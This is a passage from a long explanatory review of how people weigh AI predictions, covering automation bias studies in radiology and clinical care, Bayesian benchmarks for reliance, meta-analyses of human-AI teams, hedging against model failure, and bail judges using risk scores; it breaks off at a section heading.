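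If self-knowledge matters, underconfident people should also use the AI badly, by following it when their own judgment is better. The experiment had too few underconfident people to test this. Caplin and colleagues did check their main result in other ways. When they corrected for errors in measuring ability and calibration, the estimated benefit of being one standard deviation better calibrated rose from 1.4 to 1.8 points.

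### The replication with radiologists

Martin, who co-authored the ABCs experiment, applied the same measures to the 227 radiologists and the 15 findings with AI predictions. For each patient, he calculated the radiologist's accuracy and calibration from that radiologist's other patients, so that one-off misreadings would not distort the comparison. This gave 8,500 radiologist-patient pairs.

When Martin analyzed accuracy and calibration together, less accurate radiologists and better calibrated radiologists gained more from AI, as in the ABCs experiment. Calibration alone had no relationship with the gain (−0.01 percentage points per standard deviation). Accuracy alone had a weaker relationship than in the joint analysis (−0.34 points instead of −0.69), and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

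This happens because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated. Martin's estimates imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two measures, partly because accuracy is used to calculate calibration. Accuracy is associated with smaller gains and calibration with larger ones, so the two relationships offset each other when either measure is considered alone. A hospital that knew only how well its radiologists judged their own accuracy could not predict who would benefit.

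The evidence for calibration is also fragile. The joint estimate of about 0.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.93. When Martin analysed the three experimental designs separately, the estimates were 0.48, 0.15 and 0.81, and only the last was statistically significant. In that design, the gains may partly come from looking at each X-ray twice. The analysis was not preregistered, and it cannot show that better calibration causes larger gains.

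### Does self-knowledge matter more than trust?

In the fact-checking experiment, correcting people's confidence in their own evidence would have helped far more than correcting their trust in the AI. This comparison isn't possible for the ABCs experiment or Martin's replication, because neither included an estimate of how accurate each participant thought the AI was. Both compare people who differ in self-knowledge, but people who doubt themselves may also trust an AI more.

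The fact-checkers also already knew that the AI's probabilities were reliable, as did participants in the ABCs experiment, so there was little distrust to correct. Distrust may do more harm when people know little about an AI, as the radiologists did. To decide how much weight to give an AI, someone who knows that they are right 70% of the time also needs to know whether the AI is right 60% or 90% of the time, and how often they and the AI make the same mistakes.

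## When people follow AI advice too far

In several experiments, people followed an AI's wrong suggestions, which looks like overweighting. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as a way to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

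| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch and colleagues conclude that radiologists at every level of experience are prone to automation bias. They use the term for a tendency to favour automated suggestions, which is broader than giving those suggestions more weight than the Bayesian benchmark does. Their percentages compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the harm done by the AI. Measuring that harm would require unaided readings of the same 12 mammograms.

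### Why a Bayesian is misled too

Suppose an expert is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases and an AI in 90%, yes and no are equally often the correct answer, and the errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the AI is right almost four times as often as the expert. An expert who knows this, and has no other way to tell which of them is right, should always follow the AI. The table shows the number of correct answers in 100 cases.

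| | AI right (90 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Expert who follows the AI | 90 | 0 | 90 |

In the ten cases where the AI is wrong, the expert's accuracy falls from 70% to zero. The expert still gave the advice the right weight, and would be less accurate overall if they trusted it less.

Whether people trust an AI too much also depends on what they had reason to believe about it. A radiologist who starts with no idea of the system's accuracy, and then recognises ten correct suggestions in a row, should expect the next one to be right with a probability of 11/12, or 92%. In the main part of the mammography experiment, the suggestions were right for only 70% of the 40 images. Some of the radiologists' trust may have been too high for those images but reasonable given the first ten suggestions.

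The radiologists also rejected many correct suggestions. If the first column of the mammography table describes the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40, the inexperienced group rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, so the inexperienced radiologists would have rated more images correctly by always following the AI, even though its wrong suggestions badly misled them.

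### What a study must report

To show that people gave an AI too much weight, a study has to establish that they would have done better on average by giving it less. This requires data on how they answer the same or comparable cases without the AI, and on their results both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The mix of right and wrong advice should also match what they had been told, or could have learned, about the AI's accuracy. One clear sign of too much weight would be that people switched to the AI's answer in 100 cases, and their own first answer had been right in 60 of them.

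Many studies use a looser definition. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with residents reading breast images, counts any response that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. By that rule, the expert who correctly follows the 90% accurate AI shows automation bias in all ten cases where the AI is wrong.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter definition. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer, compare it with the share for a Bayesian decision-maker, and measure how much worse the person's decisions are because of the difference.

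Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, each about an image. The AI is right on 80% of the 50 blurred images, and the person is right on 70% of the 50 sharp ones.

| Strategy | Times the AI is followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 45 |
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 55 |
| Follow it on blurred images only | 50 | 75 |
| Follow it on all blurred images and 10 sharp ones | 60 | 71 |
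| Follow it on 60 images chosen at random | 60 | 51 |

Following the AI 60 times is over-reliance, because the best strategy follows it 50 times. But someone who picks the 60 images at random gets 24 fewer answers right than the best strategy does, and only 4 of those losses come from following the AI too often, while the other 20 come from following it on the wrong images. Guo and colleagues call the first kind reliance loss and the second discrimination loss.

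Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than a Bayesian would have, but this over-reliance lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions. The main calculation exaggerates this loss because it fits the Bayesian benchmark to the same answers it is scored on, which inflates the benchmark's score. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they used a coarser benchmark that avoids this problem.

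### Clinicians who saw wrong predictions

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied how 259 clinicians treated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician treated three patients without an AI, to measure unaided performance, and then six with one. The AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which each called for a different treatment.

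The main results cover the predictions that the researchers had identified as likely to do harm. For these, treatment accuracy was 62% without the AI and 50% among clinicians who saw its predictions. Wrong predictions increased unnecessary treatment from 40% to 55% of the cases that didn't need it, and missed treatment from 31% to 41% of the cases that did. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, but the study was too small to test whether the two groups differed.

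The experiment shows that wrong predictions caused wrong treatments. It does not show that the clinicians gave the AI too much weight, because the harmful group contained only 28 of the 135 predictions. The AI was right on about 10% of those 28 and 91% of the other 107. A gain of just over 3 points on the 107 would offset a 12-point loss on the 28, so clinicians who gave the AI the right weight could have shown the same drop on the 28.

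*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also compares readings with and without an AI. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Of the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% unremarkable with the AI and 63.3% without it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that inexperienced readers gave the AI too much weight, because any other rating could mean only a slight suspicion, and a Bayesian should usually become more suspicious when a useful AI marks something. Inexperienced readers should also change their judgments more than experts do if their own evidence is weaker.

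Wrong advice can do similar harm when people think it comes from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had.

Research on older computer aids that mark suspicious areas in medical images comes closer to showing a net harm. According to Roy and colleagues, Povyakalo and co-authors found that one such aid raised sensitivity, the share of ill patients detected, by 0.016 among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 0.145 among the six most discriminating. Sensitivity doesn't account for false alarms, so a reader could lose some of it and still make better decisions overall. But Fenton and co-authors found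 that AUC, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was also lower with computer aids across a large population, at 0.871 against 0.919.

Good readers who use AI advice correctly should not do worse with it, so results like these suggest a mistake, though not necessarily that readers gave the advice too much weight. Even advice given little weight can do harm if readers ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's.

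### When the answer key is wrong

Whether someone has relied too much on an AI also depends on who decides when the AI is wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In the session with the AI, the students gave a diagnosis before and after seeing its prediction, so the researchers could separate the students' own mistakes from those they made by following the AI.

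The AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels in the public database that supplied the X-rays. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the images independently, and after discussion the panel classified 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students seemed to over-rely on the AI either more by missing disease or more by overdiagnosing it, depending on how the researchers treated the indeterminate images.

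The AI had learned from labels in the same database. If those labels miss some disease, the AI will tend to miss it too, and a student who copies the AI will be marked correct. A study can then overstate the AI's benefit and hide over-reliance. The panel's answers are also open to question, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases.

### Combinations compared with the better of the two

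The result of a single experiment depends heavily on how often the researchers make the AI fail. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive number means the combination did better.

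| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where humans were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

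People chose among fixed options in decision tasks and produced open-ended work, such as text or images, in creation tasks. The difference between the two is statistically significant, although only 34 results came from creation tasks. Neither explaining the AI's output nor stating its confidence made a significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate how results differ with people's ability, using two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and co-authors. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

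Giving the AI too little weight could produce the same split without any difference in judgement. Suppose people always give a numerical AI forecast a weight of 0.3, and the human's and the AI's errors are unrelated. If the human's errors have a spread of 5 and the AI's a spread of 10, the combined forecast has a spread of 4.6, better than either alone. If the spreads are reversed, the same weight produces a spread of 7.2, much worse than the AI's 5.

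In the hotel task, people's final accuracy was 4 points below the AI's, so they would have done better by following it every time. When they rejected its answer, they must have been wrong more often than right. People also fell short of the AI across the experiments where it was stronger, which suggests that departing from its advice did more harm than good. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to follow AI too far.

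The results varied widely between experiments, so the pooled average is a poor guide to any particular use. The baseline is also somewhat too demanding. It is the higher of the human's and the AI's scores in each experiment, and that score tends to be a little too high because chance helps determine which one scores higher.

Newer AI systems have not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Humans working with AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded. The 0.35 estimate is based on only 171 results, since most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each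 stage.

### How people can do both

People can be misled by most of an AI's errors and still give it too little weight. Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. The person follows the AI in 60 cases but can't tell when it is right, so they follow it equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. They accept 12 of its 20 wrong answers, which looks like strong automation bias, but they also reject 32 of its 80 correct ones. They get 56 cases right, but would have gotten 80 right by always following the AI.

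Giving AI predictions a low weight also offers little protection against a confident error. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists give a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own. With those weights and an even prior, someone who starts at 40% and sees an AI prediction of 99% ends at about 70%. If the prediction is wrong, it has reversed a correct judgement, even though the person moved much less than a Bayesian with independent evidence would have.

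The weight people give AI predictions can also vary from case to case. In the photograph experiment described earlier, people underreacted to the AI on average but overreacted when it contradicted a belief they held confidently. People may also look less carefully when the AI seems sure, as the fact-checkers did. An average weight does not show this variation, and raising or lowering it would not help people learn which predictions to doubt.

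Most experiments give people little chance to learn from feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations of the AI's output but no such feedback, human–AI combinations performed worse than the better of the human or AI alone, by an effect size of 0.31. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combinations performed better by 0.30, though the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

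## Whether underweighting is a reasonable hedge against model failure

A doctor who learns that an AI is accurate on average still doesn't know whether it will be accurate for the next patient. The patient may be a child when the AI was trained on data from adults, or the hospital may have bought a new scanner whose images the AI misreads. Such a fault can make every prediction unreliable until someone notices, and the predictions may look as confident as before. The doctor may therefore give the AI less weight than its published accuracy warrants, to limit the harm if it fails. Researchers who test this doctor with an AI that works normally will record automation neglect, because their test measures the accuracy lost by underweighting the AI but not the errors avoided when it fails.

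### What a small chance of failure does to the best weight

In the earlier example with two forecasts, the human's errors have a variance of 100 (a spread of 10) and the AI's have a variance of 25 (a spread of 5). If the errors are unrelated, the AI should get a weight of 0.80. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI has failed, in which case its errors have a variance of 2,500 (a spread of 50). Its expected variance is

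0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 2,500 = 148.75

and the best fixed weight on its forecast is 100 / (100 + 148.75) = 0.40. The table gives the expected squared error of the combined forecast for three weights.

| Weight on the AI | If the AI works | If the AI has failed | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 1,604 | 99.2 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 436 | 59.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A one-in-twenty chance of failure is enough to halve the best weight from 0.80. Someone who kept to 0.80 would do hardly better, on average, than someone who ignored the AI. But an experimenter who saw the AI only when it worked would conclude that a person who halved the weight had doubled their squared error, from 20 to 40, for no reason.

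This argument holds only if the published accuracy leaves out the failures. If the AI failed at random in 5% of ordinary cases, a test on 100 cases would almost certainly include some failures, and the published variance would be far above 25. But a test at other hospitals could miss a fault that affects a whole hospital at once, however many cases the test included. Hedging therefore makes most sense when someone uses an AI in a new place or on a new kind of case.

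### Why the weight should depend on the gap

The weight of 0.40 is best only for a person who must use the same weight every time. A Bayesian would also look at how far the AI's answer is from their own. The gap between the two forecasts has a spread of about 11 if the AI works and about 51 if it has failed, so a large gap is evidence of failure. The table shows what a Bayesian should conclude, assuming normally distributed errors and no other information about the quantity.

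| Gap between the forecasts | Chance that the AI has failed | Weight on the AI | Move toward the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.79 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.76 | 15.2 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.60 | 18.0 |
| 40 | 84% | 0.16 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 | 2.2 |

The AI's prediction and the person's own estimate differ by 20 or less in about nine cases out of ten, and in those cases a Bayesian gives the AI almost full weight. When the two differ by 50, the Bayesian almost ignores the AI. This reduces the average squared error to about 29, half the error under the best fixed weight. Discounting every prediction by the same amount is therefore a less effective hedge than discounting more when the two differ more.

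Some failures don't produce a large gap between the AI's estimate and the human's. For example, an AI might respond to a damaged image with a plausible, middling number. But errors small enough to go unnoticed don't justify much caution. If the failed AI's errors had a variance of 400 instead of 2,500, the best fixed weight on its predictions would be 0.70. And if the same blurred image misleads both the human and the AI, leaning toward the human's estimate doesn't help.

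This makes the defence testable, at least for numerical predictions. If people are hedging, they should follow the AI closely when its prediction is close to their own and discount it heavily when it isn't.

### How fast evidence should remove the doubt

A hedge should also shrink as the person sees the AI get cases right. Suppose the person fears a fault that affects every prediction. A working AI is about six times as likely as a failed one to miss by 5, so three such misses raise the odds that the AI works from 19:1 to about 4,300:1, and the best weight returns to 0.80.

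Isolated failures take longer to rule out. Someone who expects one failure in 20 cases, and treats that expectation as worth 20 cases of experience, should expect one in 100 after 80 more cases without a failure. Their best fixed weight is then 0.67.

### Preparing for the worst case

So far, the person could estimate the chance of failure at 5%. Someone facing an unfamiliar AI may be unable to estimate it. Economists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty without definite probabilities. *Ambiguity, Information Quality and Asset Pricing* (Epstein and Schneider, 2004) applies the idea to information of unknown quality.

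They explain it with a thought experiment about two urns. Each urn holds one special ball, which a coin toss has made black or white, and some other balls, half black and half white. The first urn has four other balls. The second has either two or six, and you aren't told which. You draw a ball from each urn and both are black. For the first urn, the chance that the special ball is black is now 3/5. For the second, it is 2/3 if there are two other balls and 4/7 if there are six.

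Epstein and Schneider find it intuitive to prefer a bet on the first urn, whichever colour the bet is on. Someone betting on black worries that the chance of winning is only 4/7 in the second urn, compared with 3/5 in the first. Someone betting on white worries that it is only 1/3 in the second urn, compared with 2/5 in the first. No single probability for "two other balls" can justify both preferences. A person who holds both behaves as if they judged each bet by the least favourable reading of the evidence.

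Applied to an AI forecast, this rule discounts good news much more than bad news, instead of discounting both equally. Suppose a manager expects sales of 100, with an error variance of 100, and believes only that the AI's error variance is between 25 and 2,500. The correct weight on the AI is then between 0.80 and 0.04. If the AI forecasts 120, the worst case is that it is unreliable, so the manager gives it a weight of 0.04 and plans for about 101. If it forecasts 80, the worst case is that it is reliable, so the manager gives it a weight of 0.80 and plans for 84.

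The same asymmetry would appear in medicine. Suppose a doctor considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, and an AI's evidence may change the odds of disease by a factor of 9 or may be worthless. If the doctor puts a patient's chance of disease at 10% and the AI raises an alarm, the chance is now between 10% and 50%. The range is the same if the doctor starts at 50% and the AI finds nothing. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, the worst expected loss in both cases is 2 from doing nothing and 0.9 from a follow-up. A doctor who wants to minimize that worst loss therefore orders a follow-up both times, acting on the AI's alarm but ignoring its all-clear.

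By contrast, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This is only weak evidence against worst-case reasoning, because the theory concerns choices between actions, not stated probabilities. Epstein and Schneider expect the range of qualities a source might have to narrow where people can study its record statistically, so this form of caution should shrink with experience too.

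### Why a user may never find out

People can learn from experience only if they see whether the AI was right. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform a biopsy, and who is unsure whether the machine is better or worse than they are. The doctor sees whether the machine was right, and updates their belief about it, only if they perform the biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

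Suppose a better machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, a worse machine flags 70% and 30%, and 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor who trusts the better machine and biopsies only the patients it flags sees 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. A correct alarm is 9/7 times as likely from the better machine as from the worse one, but a false alarm is only a third as likely. Together, one correct alarm and one false alarm multiply the odds that the doctor has the better machine by 3/7. The doctor therefore loses trust in the better machine, because nobody checks its 810 correct all-clears.

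Once trust is low, the doctor chooses patients for biopsy by their own judgement and can then check the machine on all of them, including those it would have cleared. This comparison favours the better machine, so trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if cases needing action are rare enough, the doctor's belief about a better machine never settles. In the example, that happens when fewer than about a third of patients are ill. If more than about 65% are ill, correct alarms dominate, and the doctor can end up convinced that a worse machine is better.

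ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* emphasises that the doctor in this model overrides the machine without any prejudice against it. But the doctor isn't fully rational either. The better machine flags 180 of the 1,000 patients and the worse one flags 340, so a doctor who counted the alarms could tell them apart. The model explains how doubt can last for years, but it doesn't show that a careful user ought to keep doubting.

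### Telling people how accurate the AI is

The photograph experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) also tested whether information about an AI's accuracy changes how people use it. None of the 377 participants learned the correct answers. The researchers told 189 of them nothing about the AI. They told the other 188 that it was right about 76% of the time, that it was better than most people but worse than the best, and that it used only the photograph. This second group also saw reliability figures next to every recommendation.

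The information slightly changed what participants believed about the AI. In a survey afterwards, those who had received it estimated that the AI was right 70.9% of the time when it recommended "over 21", while the others estimated 65.1%. The true figure was 73.3%. Across all recommendations, the two groups' estimates were 68.2% and 67.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

It didn't noticeably change how the two groups answered. Each group left 78.6% of its answers unchanged, and final answers were on the correct side of 50% in 66.3% of cases in one group and 66.1% in the other.

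If participants were hedging, those who knew more about the AI's reliability should have discounted its predictions less. But this is a weak test, because the uninformed group guessed the AI's accuracy almost as well as the informed group remembered it, and the information left most doubts unchanged. Participants also can't infer from the AI's average accuracy whether it is right about a particular face, which someone hedging against unfamiliar cases would want to know.

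Even participants who had read that the AI was right 76% of the time estimated its accuracy at about 68%. They may have judged it by how often it agreed with them, which was 62.5% of the time across all participants. Someone who believes this AI is right 68% of the time should give its recommendations about two-thirds of their true log-likelihood ratio. Participants gave them an estimated weight of 0.51, so underestimating the AI's accuracy could explain much of the neglect. Underweighting for this reason would be distrust rather than a reasonable hedge, because the AI was working normally and half the participants had its record on the screen.

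### Two rules that fit better than Grether's

The researchers compared two rules that don't use likelihood ratios to a version of Grether's rule that adds a constant for a general lean toward one answer.

Under the contraction rule, which Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed in 2024, a person associates each recommendation with a particular probability and moves their own probability a fixed share of the way toward it. For "over 21", the estimated probability is 85% and the estimated share is 0.30, so someone who starts at 20% ends at 0.70 × 20 + 0.30 × 85 = 39.5%.

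Under weighted inertial updating, a person whose belief already agrees with the recommendation doesn't change it. Otherwise, they move part of the way to the nearest belief that would agree, which here is 50%. The estimated share of the distance they move is 0.56, so someone who starts at 20% and sees "over 21" ends at 0.44 × 20 + 0.56 × 50 = 36.8%.

The rules differ most when the AI contradicts a confident belief. The table compares each rule's prediction after an "over 21" recommendation with participants' average response in the corresponding range of initial beliefs.

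| First belief | Participants | Grether's rule | Contraction | Inertial updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 32% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 45% | about 53% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| 95% | about 95% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

To measure the fit, the researchers estimated each rule on 70% of the answers, predicted the remaining 30%, and repeated this for 100 random splits of the data. The mean squared error was 0.0402 for Grether's rule and 0.0336 for each of the other two. Grether's rule captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's answers, and the other two about 91%. A version of Grether's rule that allowed for overlap between the photograph and the recommendation reduced its error only slightly, to 0.0390.

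No single rule described everyone. When the researchers fitted the three rules to each participant separately, Grether's rule fit best for 38%, more than either rival. The non-Bayesian rules fit the pooled data best because they describe the average response well. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop inertial updating, and they added the contraction rule after preregistering the comparison.

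### Does the behaviour look like hedging?

The contraction rule resembles a crude hedge. A person who always moves 30% of the way to the AI's prediction is giving it a fixed weight, and the best fixed weight can be low if the AI might fail. But inertial updating fits slightly better with fewer parameters. Unlike hedging, it can also explain why participants who already put the chance of "over 21" above 62% didn't, on average, raise it when the AI agreed.

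People who hedge against model failure have the least reason to suspect one when the AI agrees with them. Someone who is 70% sure that a person is over 21 and sees this AI recommend "over 21" should move to about 87%, or to about 79% even with half the weight on the AI. Staying at 70% would be justified if the AI's evidence completely overlapped with their own, but the correlation between participants' yes-or-no judgements and the AI's was only 0.23. Some participants may have left the slider alone because moving it took effort. It seems more likely that many took "more likely over 21" to mean "above 50%" and saw no reason to change their estimate.

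Disagreement is harder to interpret here than with numerical forecasts, because the AI gave the same message whether its score was 51% or 99%, so participants couldn't see how far it was from their own view. Suppose a participant thinks the recommendation might be a coin toss, with the same chance for every photograph. That doubt lowers the likelihood ratio of "over 21" by the same amount whatever the participant believed beforehand. A 5% chance of a coin toss lowers it from 2.75 to 2.61. Lowering it enough to produce the estimated weight of 0.51 would take a chance of about 49%.

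Participants' average responses differed greatly depending on their starting belief. Among those who started near 45%, the average belief after "over 21" implies that the odds rose by a factor of about 1.4. Among those who started at 10% or less, the factor was about 18. The averages combine people who didn't change their belief with people who changed it a lot, but the pattern is clear. If people grew suspicious of an AI when it contradicted something they were sure of, one would expect the opposite pattern.

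Large revisions may still have been sensible. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, so many confident beliefs must have been wrong. The researchers calculate that updating was most valuable when the AI contradicted a confident belief. People who are contradicted may come to doubt themselves more than the AI, which is a reasonable response to their own fallibility but leads them to give the AI more weight.

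A defender of hedging could reply that participants had their own ideas about which photographs would confuse the AI. Data on beliefs alone can't refute this. The researchers show that if the AI's reliability can vary freely from one photograph to the next, Bayes' rule can accommodate any change from one belief to another, as long as neither is 0% or 100%. The defence therefore predicts nothing unless the defender specifies when people will discount the AI and when they won't.

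Other comparisons also give it little support:

- After what looked to them like an obvious mistake by the AI, participants revised their next answer in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the fact that some people rarely revise anything. Someone who feared a lasting fault should have become clearly more cautious.
- In an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people received identical advice labelled as coming from a human or from an AI. The researchers' reanalysis found similar updating under both labels, so people weren't discounting the AI for dangers peculiar to machines.
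- In the radiologists' data, where the AI gave probabilities, the researchers found suggestive signs of the same pattern. When the AI was fairly certain, radiologists moved more if it contradicted an extreme belief than if they had been undecided.

Experience seems to reduce discounting in at least one hospital system. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected far fewer of the AI's flagged cases by the second year. The rejection rate fell sharply at first and then leveled off. Hedging against an untried system should produce this pattern, but so would growing automation bias, as the researchers point out.

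The case for underweighting as a hedge is weakest when people know that the AI is calibrated. A calibrated prediction of 90% already accounts for the AI's failures, so discounting it further counts them twice. Doubt remains reasonable only if the new cases differ from those used to check the calibration. The fact-checkers knew that their AI was calibrated, and they gave its evidence a weight of 0.8, close to the correct 1. Their larger error was overconfidence in their own evidence, which the possibility of AI failure does not justify.

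Hedging is therefore a good reason to be cautious with an AI that nobody has tested where it is being used. But it doesn't explain well why people in these experiments revised their judgments most when the AI contradicted them and hardly responded when it agreed.

### Protection against blame

A person may also discount an AI to hedge against blame rather than model failure. Suppose that when a doctor and an AI disagree, the AI is right 60% of the time and the doctor 40%, so following the AI gives more accurate decisions. If the doctor would get twice as much blame for an error made by following the AI as for one made on their own judgement, the expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for following it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for overriding it, so a doctor who wants to minimize blame would override the AI even when they know it is more likely to be right.

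Blame can also push people to follow the AI too often. Suppose "the computer recommended it" is a good excuse, so a doctor is blamed twice as much for an error after overriding the AI as for an error after following it. To minimize blame, the doctor should follow the AI even when it is right in only 40% of disagreements. A judge with a risk score may face pressure in either direction.

People who underweight an AI's predictions as a hedge against its errors should do so less when they have evidence that it is reliable. That evidence may have little effect on people who are hedging against blame, because their risk depends on who gets punished for which mistakes. Researchers can distinguish these motives by asking for a private probability as well as a decision that others will see. Someone who doubts the AI will discount it in both, while someone who fears blame may accept its probability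 and still decide against it. In the photograph experiment, participants earned money for accurate probabilities and had no superior or patient to answer to, so fear of blame is unlikely to explain the neglect found there.

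## Judges who see risk scores

When police in the United States arrest someone, a bail judge decides, often within minutes, whether that person can go home before the trial. In many courts the judge first sees a pretrial risk score, a prediction of whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. The judges' decisions have real consequences, and they may be blamed if someone they release commits a serious crime. But judges don't state probabilities, so researchers have to infer whether they gave the score the right weight only from whom they release.

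### What the score adds to what the judge knows

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm gives points for facts such as a defendant's age, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges, and being on parole or probation. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing all others, sometimes with regular check-ins.

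The judge sees a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also contains private information, meaning facts the algorithm doesn't use. These include the defendant's race and gender, a detailed description of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and an officer's notes on matters such as mental illness or threats to a victim. Judges in this city usually decide from the report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes.

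The judge has all the information that went into the score, and more. A judge who weighed all of it correctly would learn nothing from the score. The score can still help, because people find it hard to work out how much each fact should count.

The judges responded to the algorithm's recommendations. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation switches from release to detention. But the judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

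### The selective-labels problem

The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. Misconduct is therefore a natural measure of their decisions, but researchers can observe it only among the defendants whom judges released. Lakkaraju and co-authors called this the selective-labels problem in 2017.

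Suppose 100 defendants have low scores, and 20 of them would commit misconduct if released. The algorithm would release all 100, so its misconduct rate would be 20%. A judge detains 30 of the 100. If the judge is good at recognising risk, those 30 might include 15 of the 20 who would commit misconduct, and only 5 of the 70 released defendants (7%) would do so. If the judge is bad at it, the 30 might include only 3 of the 20, and 17 of the 70 (24%) would commit misconduct.

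A researcher who used the released defendants to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate would get 7% in the first case and 24% in the second. The estimate makes the algorithm look too good when the judge is skilled and too bad when the judge is not. More cases from the same judge would not correct this error. Angelova and colleagues found that, under the best and worst possible assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

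### How the assignment of cases helps

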